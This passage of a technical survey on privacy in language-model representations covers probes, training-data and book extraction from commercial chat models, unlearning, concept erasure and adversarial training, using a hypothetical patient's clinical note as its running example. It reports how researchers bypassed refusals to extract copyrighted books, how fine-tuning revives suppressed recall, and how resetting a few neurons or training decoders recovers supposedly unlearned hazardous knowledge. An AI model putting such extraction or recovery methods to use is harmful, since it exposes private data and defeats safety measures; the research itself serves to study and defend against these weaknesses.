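A successful probe, by contrast, can lead us to overestimate what the language model has inferred. Suppose an attacker has 50,000 labelled notes and trains a large network on hidden states from the first layer, where the vector at "lithium" may encode little more than the word itself. The network could learn from the labels that lithium is associated with bipolar disorder. The attack would be just as harmful to Keller, but it would not show that the language model had inferred her diagnosis, or that its hidden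 states reveal more than the note does. Song and Raghunathan point out that with enough labels, inferring an attribute is ordinary supervised learning, which is why they gave their attacker so few.

Their comparison with a network trained on the raw sentences is one control for this. If the probe does no better than a classifier trained on the same labels and the text itself, the model's processing has not made the attribute easier to learn. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) uses another control, testing whether the attacker's model assigns a higher probability to the hidden words when it has the original text's embedding. This separates what the embedding leaks from what the attacker's model could have guessed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines a general measure of this type, called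 usable conditional information, which measures what a vector adds to something the observer already has.

To test the probe itself, a tester randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary to one of two groups and trains the probe to predict the group from the word's hidden state. Because the groups are meaningless, a probe that succeeds must have memorised each word's group. If it does nearly as well on these random labels as on real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about the model. Another common check is to run the same probe on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing from text.

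None of these controls shows whether a model uses the attribute when it writes, so Chen and colleagues changed the hidden states while the model was answering, pushing them in the direction that a probe associates with, say, an older or younger user. They asked 30 questions for each attribute and had GPT-4 judge which of two answers suited which type of user. With probes trained on the final token of the user's last message, GPT-4 matched the answers correctly for 93 to 100 per cent of the questions. In one case, the model had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers shifted its hidden states towards low socioeconomic status, it wrote that there were no direct flights.

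Probes trained after the added sentence "I think the age of this user is" predicted attributes slightly more accurately than the others but were worse at changing the model's answers, with a success rate of only 80 to 93 per cent. A probe's accuracy is therefore an imperfect guide to what the model relies on. Even a wrong prediction can reflect how the model is treating a user. In the user study, one man had not mentioned his gender, and the dashboard classified him as female while the chatbot kept recommending dresses.

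## Suppressing information at the output: refusals, filters and unlearning

If a hospital finds that its model has memorised Maria Keller's note, the surest remedy is to delete the note from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Few developers can afford to do that for every complaint, so they usually try to keep the text out of the model's output instead. They can train the model to refuse some requests, add a filter that blocks certain outputs, or use unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data. Developers judge all three methods mainly by what the model writes. Outsiders can get information from the model only through its output, but someone who holds the weights can bypass the output.

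### What commercial models still gave away

Developers train commercial chat models to hold conversations, so these models seldom complete a passage when a user types its beginning. A model may still have memorized the passage. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, developed two attacks that undo this part of the training and used them to recover thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models.

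In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They chose 13 books, 11 of them still under US copyright, mostly because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced text without refusing, but the researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

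Near-verbatim recall is the share of a book's words that a model reproduces in the right order, in near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it was 95.8 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent for Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent for GPT-4.1. The models received only a short opening from the book, so memorisation is by far the most likely explanation for passages this long.

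That novel is an extreme case. Most of the experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of four books, two of them in copyright. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from the single most successful run and the settings differed between models.

The refusals did make extraction harder. GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many attempts as Claude 3.7 Sonnet before it began to reproduce *Harry Potter*, and it refused to continue after the first chapter. This does not mean that GPT-4.1 had memorised less of the book. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the problem in September 2025, and three months later their method still worked on some of the systems. These figures may not apply to the newer models the companies have since released.

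Further training can also weaken such safeguards. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* found that fine-tuning revives models' recall of copyrighted books, and some providers let customers fine-tune their models. Cooper and colleagues object to the study's method, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect itself is plausible because developers teach a model to refuse by adjusting its weights late in training, and a customer's fine-tuning can adjust them again.

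### What unlearning is supposed to do

Unlearning is meant to remove text from a model, whereas refusal training teaches the model to withhold it. Most unlearning methods lower the probability the model gives to the unwanted text while also training it on material it should keep. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers this probability relative to the one the original model gave, which damages the model less than maximising its error on the text. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead pushes the hidden states at chosen layers away from their usual values when the model reads unwanted material.

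Researchers usually test these methods on three public benchmarks. TOFU consists of questions about 200 invented authors, and information about them appears only in the benchmark's training data. MUSE uses news articles and books, and WMDP uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

Researchers questioned whether such methods remove anything as early as 2023, when Patil, Hase and Bansal published *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, a paper on extraction attacks. A year later, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, then asked about others that nobody could infer from the first group. Accuracy returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning, according to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The models could not have learned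 the second group of facts from the fine-tuning, so they must still have held them.

### A silent output and an informative hidden state

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that a model's output can reveal nothing about a fact that its hidden states still encode. The proof concerns the last step of the computation, in which the output layer turns the final hidden state $R$ into a list of scores, one per token:

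$$V = WR + b.$$

Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

A hypothetical model has a vocabulary of two tokens, "bipolar" and "epilepsy". One number in its hidden state, $r$, is 1 for patients with bipolar disorder and 0 for patients with epilepsy. Before unlearning, the output layer gives "bipolar" a score of $6r$ and "epilepsy" a score of 3. Unlearning changes the output layer so that both tokens get a score of $3r$.

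| Patient's diagnosis | $r$ | Scores before | Probability of "bipolar" before | Scores after | Probability of "bipolar" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder | 1 | 6 and 3 | 95% | 3 and 3 | 50% |
| Epilepsy | 0 | 0 and 3 | 5% | 0 and 0 | 50% |

After unlearning, a user who sees only the output learns nothing about the diagnosis. But $r$ has not changed, so anyone who can read the hidden state can still learn the diagnosis. Putting back the old output layer would restore the original answers.

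The theorem extends this to larger models and to directions in which the scores rise by almost the same amount. Let $v$ be a direction in the space of hidden states, written as a vector of length 1. The list $Wv$ then gives the change in each token's score when the hidden state moves one unit along $v$. Reisizadeh and colleagues call $v$ $\varepsilon$-insensitive if every entry in the list is within $\varepsilon$ of some common value. They prove two bounds:

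$$I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S; R) \ge \frac{1}{2} \log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right).$$

Here $S$ is the secret, $C$ is the text so far and $Z$ is the next token. For each value of the secret, $\mu_S$ is the average position of the hidden state along $v$, and $\tau^2$ is the variance around that average. The entropy power $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely the averages are spread, and equals their variance if they are normally distributed.

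Suppose they do, with a variance of 15, and the scatter has a variance of 1. The hidden state then contains at least $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 16 = 2$ bits of information about the secret. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the next token reveals at most about 0.002 bits. The bound for the token depends on $\varepsilon$, a property of the output layer, while the bound for the hidden state depends only on the layers below it. Training can therefore reduce the leak at the output to zero while leaving the hidden state as informative as before.

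The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't establish that it happens in unlearned models. A real vocabulary has many more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions, so a direction that raises every score by exactly the same amount will be rare. The second bound assumes a secret that varies continuously, such as the meaning of a sentence. For a yes-or-no secret, $N(\mu_S)$ is zero and the bound provides no guarantee, although the two-token example shows that the information can still be there.

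### Reading the forgotten answers

To find out whether real unlearned models behave this way, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output layer, which they call a decoder, for each layer of an unlearned model. A decoder is a probe that writes free text instead of predicting one property. Each decoder started as a copy of the model's output layer and was trained to produce the forgotten answers from the hidden states at its layer. The researchers used 80 per cent of the material the model was supposed to forget for training and the other 20 per cent for testing.

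One MUSE question is about the year in which, according to Elton John, the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for him and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. Llama 2 7B answered 2004 after unlearning with NPO and 2000 after unlearning with SimNPO. For both models, the decoder at layer 28, three layers before the last, gave 2005. This example is weak evidence on its own, because the couple's civil partnership in December 2005 was widely reported, and a model could infer the year without the article.

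Across the TOFU benchmark, almost every unlearned model leaked more through the decoders than through its output. On the MUSE benchmark, models unlearned with NPO produced almost none of the forgotten articles word for word, but decoders at several layers still recovered a significant amount of the text.

RMU looked like the most successful method on the biology questions in WMDP because it reduced multiple-choice accuracy to 31.2 per cent, compared with 41.6 for SimNPO and 42.5 for NPO. Yet it leaked the most to the decoders. Unlearning can easily make a model fail a multiple-choice test, since it only has to disturb the ranking of a few answers at a single position.

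These comparisons probably overstate how much the models retained. A decoder trained on four-fifths of the forgotten material learns what sort of answer is likely, and can predict some of the rest from that alone. Training the same decoders on a model that never saw the material would measure this effect, but Reisizadeh and colleagues report no such test.

### Where the knowledge went

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. They trained no decoders, so their evidence does not have this weakness. They examined 23 public models that had been made to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. When the models had to choose among four lettered answers, some scored close to 25 per cent, the rate for guessing. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probability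 each model gave to the full text of each answer. 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

The methods hide the knowledge in at least two ways. Some push the hidden states in one direction whenever the text is about cybersecurity, which disrupts the rest of the computation. Shone and Dunlap removed this push for two such methods, and the share of questions with the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* had earlier described RMU in similar terms, as flooding the hidden states with junk. Removing the junk recovered much, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge, so RMU may have removed some of it.

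With other methods, including NPO and SimNPO, the correct answer seems to form in the middle layers, and later layers suppress it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) gives a similar explanation, that unlearning adds neurons that suppress the information and leaves the neurons that encode it intact. Later training can disrupt the suppressing neurons and bring the information back. In several of the models that Shone and Dunlap tested, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state restored some of the suppressed answers.

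Cybersecurity may be harder to remove from a model than one patient's phone number, because it is a broad subject that the model learns from many documents. A model cannot rebuild the number from related facts, so removing it would be permanent. However, nothing in these results suggests that the same unlearning methods would remove the number instead of hiding it.

### Training against the decoders

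Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a remedy called Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), which uses the decoders during unlearning. In simplified notation, it looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$F(\theta) + \alpha K(\theta) - \beta D(\theta).$$

$F$ is the usual NPO penalty for producing the unwanted text, and $K$ is the model's error on material it should keep. $D$ is the average error of decoders trained as well as possible to read the unwanted text from the hidden states of four of the model's layers. Because of the minus sign, training changes the hidden states so that even the best decoders do badly. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the three goals. PARS added about two hours to training runs that otherwise took one or two, and needed 15 to 50 per cent more memory.

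The table gives results on the MUSE news articles, on a scale from 0 to 100. SAM is a version of NPO designed to withstand relearning, in which an attacker briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model on a small part of the forgotten material. The fifth column gives the score for the worst leak among 64 sampled answers.

| Model | Word-for-word recall | The same after relearning | Recall of forgotten facts | Worst leak in 64 answers | Recall of facts to keep |
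|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | 96.4 | 55.2 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 92.0 | 40.3 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 90.9 | 41.8 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 80.6 | 41.7 |

PARS resists relearning clearly better than the other methods, but it is far from erasing the articles. It cut recall of the forgotten facts by a little over a third, but also cut recall of the facts the model should have kept by about a quarter. The score for 64 answers fell only from 96.4 to 80.6. Some of that score must come from lucky guesses, since 64 attempts at a year will often include the right one, but the share can't be determined without a model that never saw the articles. On TOFU, PARS did no better than plain NPO after relearning.

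The relearning scores also need careful interpretation, because Reisizadeh and colleagues tested recall on all the forgotten material, including the part they had just used for fine-tuning. The model unlearned with SimNPO scored 78.9 after relearning, well above the 56.3 it scored before any unlearning, so the fine-tuning must have taught it some of the text afresh. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by testing only facts they had left out of the fine-tuning.

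When Reisizadeh and colleagues ran the stag party question on the PARS model, the decoder at layer 28 produced only "2 Silicon Valley techies". But layer 28 is one of the four layers that PARS trained against, so PARS could succeed most easily there. Other types of decoder, or decoders at other layers, might recover more.

PARS may also have made the text it was meant to hide identifiable. Reisizadeh and colleagues ran a membership test on the TOFU material, in which a lower score indicates weaker memorisation. The original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scored −104.6. The researchers count PARS's low score as a success, but a model that had never been trained on the material would probably give it an unremarkable score. An attacker who found a text with such an extreme score could suspect that the developer had tried to remove it. In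 a case like Keller's, that could reveal that the hospital once held a note about her.

### When the attacker sees only the output

A defence at the output can protect against users of a chat service, who cannot train decoders, reset neurons or read hidden states. The first of the two bounds implies that each token reveals very little about the secret as long as $\varepsilon$ is small, however much the hidden state contains.

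The protection weakens as the attacker collects more text. In the numerical example, the limit was about 0.002 bits per token. These limits add up across tokens, so after about 900 tokens they reach the 2 bits that the hidden state was certain to contain, and the theorem no longer rules out full disclosure. A service relying on this bound would have to limit how many questions a user can ask about the same person.

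The number of queries an attacker can make also matters. *Red teaming LLM unlearning* reports that a model unlearned with LUNAR gave the forgotten answer about 5 per cent of the time in one attempt, and about 30 per cent of the time within 16 attempts. If every question had the same 5 per cent chance, at least one of 16 attempts would have succeeded about 56 per cent of the time. The leaks were therefore concentrated in some of the questions, and the average rate would understate the risk to a patient whose record was among them. An attacker with the weights could also train the model further by rewarding leaked answers, which raised the success rate for a single attempt to 60 per cent.

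Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, found much higher rates using only questions and answers. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on all of TOFU, then applied four unlearning methods, including NPO, SimNPO and RMU, to make it forget two of the invented authors. Three of the methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of how closely an unlearned model resembles one that never saw the authors. A second language model then asked 40 questions about the two authors in various ways and reworded those that failed. Between 72.8 and 84.3 per cent of the responses counted as leaks, compared with 87.5 per cent before unlearning. Microsoft Research's announcement of the study, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), describes a gap between appearing to forget information and preventing its recovery.

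The gap is probably real, but the figures are less certain than they look. Gupta and colleagues used another language model to classify responses as leaks, and its labels matched a human reviewer's on only seven of ten. It labelled one response a leak because it gave the occupations of an author's parents, although both were wrong. The paper also gives no leak rate for a model that was never trained on information about the authors. That rate would not be zero, because some answers are easy to guess, such as whether an author is male or female. The difference between 87.5 and 72.8 per cent might then represent a larger share of what there was to forget.

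Gupta and colleagues recovered much less when they translated the questions into seven languages without otherwise disguising them. Only 33 of 1,116 responses counted as leaks. But for this test they measured how many words each response shared with the reference answer. If the references were in English, a correct answer in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese would have scored close to zero, which may be why they found no leaks in those three languages.

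The same study tested two defences that use less computation, adding examples or trained vectors to the prompt instead of changing the weights. With two authors to forget, they scored 0.27 and 0.41 on the measure of resemblance, but with 20 authors both scored less than 0.01. A hospital that had to honour hundreds of deletion requests could not rely on them.

A filter can block information that the model still retains, but the filter itself can leak information. To block Keller's phone number specifically, it needs a copy of the number or a code computed from it, which the hospital then has to protect. If the filter blocks only numbers from real patients' records, a user could ask the model to repeat candidate numbers and see which ones the filter blocks. Blocking every phone number would avoid revealing which ones are in the records, but it would also prevent patients from getting the clinic's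 number.

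## Erasing a chosen attribute from a representation

Concept erasure removes a chosen attribute from a vector before anyone else receives it. For example, a clinic might want to erase patients' diagnoses from its stored vectors before sharing them with a search company. Much of the research aims to stop hiring or lending software from using race or gender. Erasure is harder when the goal is privacy, because the recipient may want the attribute and can train any probe to find it.

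### Removing one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a yes-or-no attribute, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors.
2. Take the direction in which the classifier's weights point, which is the only direction it uses.
3. Subtract from every vector its component along that direction. The classifier now gives all vectors the same score.
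4. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors and repeat, until no linear classifier beats the base rate.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on GloVe, a table of vectors for single words, to hide whether a word is associated with men or with women. At first, a linear classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3 per cent, about the same as guessing. But a network with one hidden layer was still right 85.0 per cent of the time.

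Each round can also remove information unrelated to the attribute. In one test on BERT, an early language model from Google, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions in the model's vectors to hide a word's part of speech. A linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than the base rate.

### The same result from one formula

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, reported that test and replaced the repeated training with a single calculation, which removed only 17 dimensions. They proved that linear predictors can learn nothing about an attribute exactly when every group has the same mean vector. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the attribute and each number in the vector. It is therefore enough to bring the group means together, and LEACE does this with the smallest possible average squared change that a linear map with a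 constant shift can achieve:

$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W \,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- $x - \mathbb{E}[X]$ is the vector minus the average of all vectors.
- $W$ is a whitening matrix, which stretches and rotates the cloud of vectors until it spreads equally in every direction.
- $\Sigma_{XZ}$ lists the covariance of each number in the vector with the attribute $Z$. The projection $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ keeps only the part of the whitened vector that is correlated with $Z$.
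- $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from $x$.

Belrose and colleagues give an example where each vector has two numbers and could represent a patient at a clinic. The first number, $x_1$, is 1 for older patients and −1 for younger ones. The attribute $Z$ is 1 for patients with bipolar disorder and −1 for the rest. The second number is $x_2 = x_1 + Z$. The four combinations of age group and diagnosis are equally common.

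| Patient | Bipolar disorder | Original vector | Second number set to zero | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Yes | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Older | No | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Younger | Yes | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Younger | No | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The mean vector is (0, 1) for patients with the disorder and (0, −1) for the others, so the difference lies entirely in the second number. Setting that number to zero hides the diagnosis but changes the vectors more than necessary, because the second number also depends on age. The covariances are

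$$\Sigma_{XX} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{XZ} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and with these values the formula reduces to $r(x_1, x_2) = (x_1, x_1)$. LEACE keeps the part of the second number that age explains and removes the rest. The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for setting the number to zero.

After LEACE, no linear predictor has a lower average penalty than the best constant prediction, for any convex penalty, including the one used to train logistic regression. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output for the group's mean vector, and under a convex penalty, replacing varied outputs with their average never increases the total penalty. If all groups have the same mean, the predictor therefore can't do better than giving everyone the same answer. The guarantee is exact for the data used to calculate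 the covariances and only approximate for new patients.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. Erasure does much more damage when a model relies on the attribute. They also removed part of speech from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, starting with the lowest because each change alters the layers above. The model's average loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas removing random directions had no measurable effect.

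### What equal means do not hide

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank people by the attribute when both groups have the same mean. Suppose a probe gives every patient without bipolar disorder a score of 0. Of those with it, nine in ten score 1 and the rest score −9. Both groups average 0, so the guarantee holds. If the groups are equally large, an attacker who predicts bipolar disorder for everyone who scores above 0.5 is still right 95 per cent of the time. The guarantee doesn't rule this out because it covers only convex penalties, and the share of wrong answers is not convex.

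Nonlinear probes are a more general problem. In the XOR example, where a patient has bipolar disorder if two numbers differ, both groups already have the same mean, so LEACE would leave the vectors unchanged. A network with two hidden units could still recover every diagnosis.

The XOR example also shows how prior knowledge can defeat linear erasure. An attacker who already knows the first number needs only a linear probe on the second. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the same weakness in biographies, where erasure may hide gender across the whole dataset but not among nurses. They reduced it by training each round's classifier on people in a single profession. A clinic could similarly train each classifier on a single age group or ward, but it would have to anticipate which facts an attacker might know.

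### Erasure against nonlinear probes

To defeat every probe, a developer has to make the vector statistically independent of the attribute. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that a developer can't do this efficiently without damaging the vector, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the vector could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and erasing it would probably be as hard as decrypting it.

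Some early nonlinear methods mapped the vectors into a richer space and applied linear erasure there, which protects only against probes that are linear in that space. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) criticises later methods that learn invertible functions. An invertible function removes no information, since anyone who knows it can reverse it, and training only makes these functions nearly impossible to invert. The paper describes nonlinear erasure as "largely an open problem".

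Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, made considerable progress in practice. Their method, Obliviator, reduces the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) between the vector and the attribute in stages, while trying to preserve the vector's information about a useful task. The HSIC measures dependence by adding up squared covariances between smooth functions of the vector and smooth functions of the attribute. With a suitable family of functions, the HSIC is zero only if the two are independent.

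Akbari and colleagues found that nonlinear probes could still predict the erased attribute from BERT's vectors 8 to 14 percentage points better than chance after the best of the earlier methods. Their own method, Obliviator, brought the strongest of several probes close to chance. The loss in task performance was mild for vectors from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model when Obliviator also had labels for the task, and more noticeable for BERT without them. However, Obliviator estimates dependence from a limited sample, so a probe that finds a less smooth pattern might still recover the attribute.

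Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, report a better trade-off than Obliviator without using task labels. They train an encoder to produce the erased vector and a decoder to rebuild the original from the erased vector and the attribute. Training minimises the rebuilding error and the HSIC together. They prove that if the decoder rebuilds every vector perfectly and the erased vector is fully independent of the attribute, the encoder has removed only the attribute. They state that real training may not reach this ideal case.

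They also assume that everything else in the vector is independent of the attribute, which is rarely true of clinical notes. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) analyses the resulting trade-off between hiding an attribute and keeping the rest. A simple version follows from the definition of mutual information. If the erased vector $X'$ is independent of the attribute $Z$, then

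$$I(X'; X) \le H(X \mid Z).$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the original vector that remains once the attribute is known. Erasure must remove anything that the attribute fully determines. A partial link also limits what the vector can keep. For example, taking lithium suggests bipolar disorder, so a search company could not use vectors that fully hid the diagnosis to find patients on lithium.

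### Training against a discriminator

The methods above change vectors that a finished model has produced. In adversarial training, the developer trains the model itself to produce vectors without the attribute. The developer also trains a second network, the discriminator, to predict the attribute from the vector, and trains the model to make those predictions fail.

Let $h(x)$ be the vector for a text $x$, $c$ the classifier for the useful task, $d$ the discriminator, $y$ the correct answer to the task and $z$ the attribute. If $L$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, the two objectives are

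$$\min_{d} \; L\big(d(h(x)), z\big), \qquad \min_{h,\,c} \; L\big(c(h(x)), y\big) - L\big(d(h(x)), z\big).$$

The minus sign lowers the model's loss when the discriminator makes mistakes. Developers usually implement it with a gradient reversal layer between the vector and the discriminator. This layer passes the vector on unchanged but multiplies the gradient that comes back by $-\lambda$. The signal that improves the discriminator's predictions therefore also trains the model to make them less accurate, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this effect on the model.

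Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed why the discriminator's failure is poor evidence of privacy. They trained a small network to judge whether tweets were positive or negative. The attribute to erase was whether a tweet's author wrote in African-American or Standard American English, which they used as a proxy for race. Both groups were equally common, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Without adversarial training, a probe correctly identified the attribute from the network's vectors 64.5 per cent of the time.

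With adversarial training, the discriminator's accuracy fell to 49.0 per cent. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new probe with the same design on the same data. Its accuracy was 56.0 per cent, and 59.7 per cent on tweets not used in the adversarial training. In three further tests, on race, gender and age, new probes scored between 57.3 and 63.1 per cent, although the discriminators were again near chance.

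A likely reason is that the discriminator must adapt to vectors that change at every step, while a fresh probe trains on fixed vectors. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the possibility that the network had removed the attribute only from the vectors of its training tweets, because probes could recover it from those too. Using five discriminators at once reduced the fresh probe's accuracy to 54.8 per cent, but with ten, the network could no longer learn its task.

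### Two vectors from the same clinical note

In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) applied adversarial training to Llama-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned to write hospital summaries. In their scenario, a hospital restricts access to its notes but keeps a vector for each one for search or monitoring. An analyst who can see only the vectors tries to infer the race the hospital recorded for each patient.

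The notes came from a public research collection of deidentified records from one US hospital. The model never received the race field, so any clues about race came from the text. For the probes, Liu and colleagues sampled equal numbers of patients' notes from five categories (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and other), so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network on 20,000 notes and tested them on 2,500 notes from other patients.

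They examined two vectors, both computed before the model generated any text. One was the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The other was the average of that layer's hidden states over all the prompt's tokens, which is commonly used for search.

Liu and colleagues' defence, SurfaceLoRA, attaches a discriminator with gradient reversal to the final-token vector. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small added matrices, a standard technique called LoRA. They saved the model at intervals during training and chose the version that wrote the best summaries among those whose leak on a separate set of notes was within 2.5 percentage points of chance. The table gives the accuracy of fresh probes.

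| Vector | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token | Without the defence | 23.0% | 21.9% |
| Final token | SurfaceLoRA | 20.3% | 20.6% |
| Average | Without the defence | 31.6% | – |
| Average | SurfaceLoRA | 31.6–32.3% | 27.0–32.6% |

SurfaceLoRA reduced the accuracy of predicting the attribute from the final-token vector to close to chance, but the attribute remained about as easy to predict from the averaged vector as before. The ranges cover averages taken from different layers, and the figure of 31.6 per cent without the defence comes from the notes used to choose between versions.

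The summaries remained useful. Liu and colleagues scored them with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with the one a doctor wrote. The original model scored 12.9 out of 100, compared with 15.0 with ordinary fine-tuning and 14.5 with SurfaceLoRA.

The improvement in the final-token vector is less certain than it looks in the table. Without the defence, the probes were only two or three points above chance, and each figure could be off by about 1.6 points because there were only 2,500 test notes. On the notes used to choose the version, the SurfaceLoRA model scored 22.3 per cent, hardly better than the 22.9 per cent of a model trained without the defence. The chosen version ran for 1,200 steps. When SurfaceLoRA ran for 2,000, as the undefended model in the table did, the two probes were back at 22.7 and 22.8 per cent. However, similar drops on a Qwen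 model and on a second set of hospital data make a real effect more plausible.

Stronger pressure, with $\lambda$ at 0.5 instead of 0.02, did not help. The ROUGE-L score fell to about 7 after 2,000 steps, and the linear probe still scored 22.8 per cent. Telling the original model to stay neutral about race also failed. The linear probe scored 23.4 per cent, and 46 per cent of the summaries now contained general terms such as "race" or "ethnicity", which had hardly appeared before.

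### Why the average stayed readable

The discriminator received only the final-token vector, so training did not reward removing clues at other positions. In a left-to-right model, the hidden states at earlier positions do not depend on the last token. Training could therefore reduce what attention copied to the last position while leaving the clues at earlier positions intact.

Averaging can also make faint clues easier to detect, which Liu and colleagues suggest as an explanation. Suppose a patient's race shifts one number in the hidden state by 0.1 at each of 900 positions, and unrelated differences between tokens scatter that number by about 1. At a single position, the shift is too small to distinguish from the scatter. If the scatter is independent between positions, averaging divides it by the square root of 900, to about 0.03, while the shift remains 0.1. Neighbouring words are related,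 so the real gain would be smaller.

Liu and colleagues then trained against the average directly, with a stronger discriminator and $\lambda$ as high as 1. This reduced the linear probe's accuracy to 30.8 per cent at best, from 31.6 per cent without any adversarial pressure. Protecting the average may require changing more of the model than LoRA's small matrices allow.

Gender was harder to hide than race. The two gender groups were equally common, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. SurfaceLoRA reduced the linear probe's accuracy from 76.9 to 70.0 per cent on the final-token vector, and from 99.7 to 99.5 per cent on the averaged vector. This is unsurprising, because clinical notes are full of words such as "he" and "she".

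The summaries revealed more about race than the cleaned vector did. A classifier that read only the summaries identified the patient's race correctly 29.9 per cent of the time with SurfaceLoRA, 30.6 per cent with the original model and 29.8 per cent when doctors had written the summaries. The generated summaries rarely mentioned race explicitly, so the clues may lie in patients' illnesses, medicines and social circumstances. The model can still use the hidden states at every position of the note as it writes, so removing information about race from one vector does not remove it from the summary.

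### What an audit has to test

Liu and colleagues conclude that a hospital should test the exact vector it stores or shares. A good result for the final-token vector doesn't show that averaged vectors are safe to put in a search index. The hospital also has to repeat the test whenever it trains the model further, because accuracy rose between 1,200 and 2,000 steps. It needs to train new probes for each test, since Elazar and Goldberg showed that the discriminator's own score can be misleading.

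Such an audit covers one attribute at a time. The hospital would need separate labels and probes for age, language, insurance status and each diagnosis it wanted to hide. Removing one attribute may leave the others readable, and a vector that hid every attribute would no longer be useful.

Inversion may still be possible even when race predictions are no better than chance. The proof that different prompts give different hidden states also applies to models trained against a discriminator, so the cleaned final-token vector almost certainly still identifies the note. An attacker with the model's weights could test candidate notes against the vector, then read the matching note for clues to the patient's race.

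## Compressing or adding noise to a shared representation, and the limits of doing so

Erasing one attribute from a note's vector doesn't stop an attacker from recovering the rest of the note. Other defences try to keep only the information a task needs. Researchers have tested many of them on split inference, also called collaborative inference, in which the user's device runs a model's first layers and a server runs the rest.

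### What crosses the split

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, give two main reasons for splitting a model. Phones cannot run the largest models, and vendors do not want to hand over all of their weights. If $h_0$ stands for the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and $F_C$ for the device's layers, the server receives the hidden states

$$h = F_C(h_0).$$

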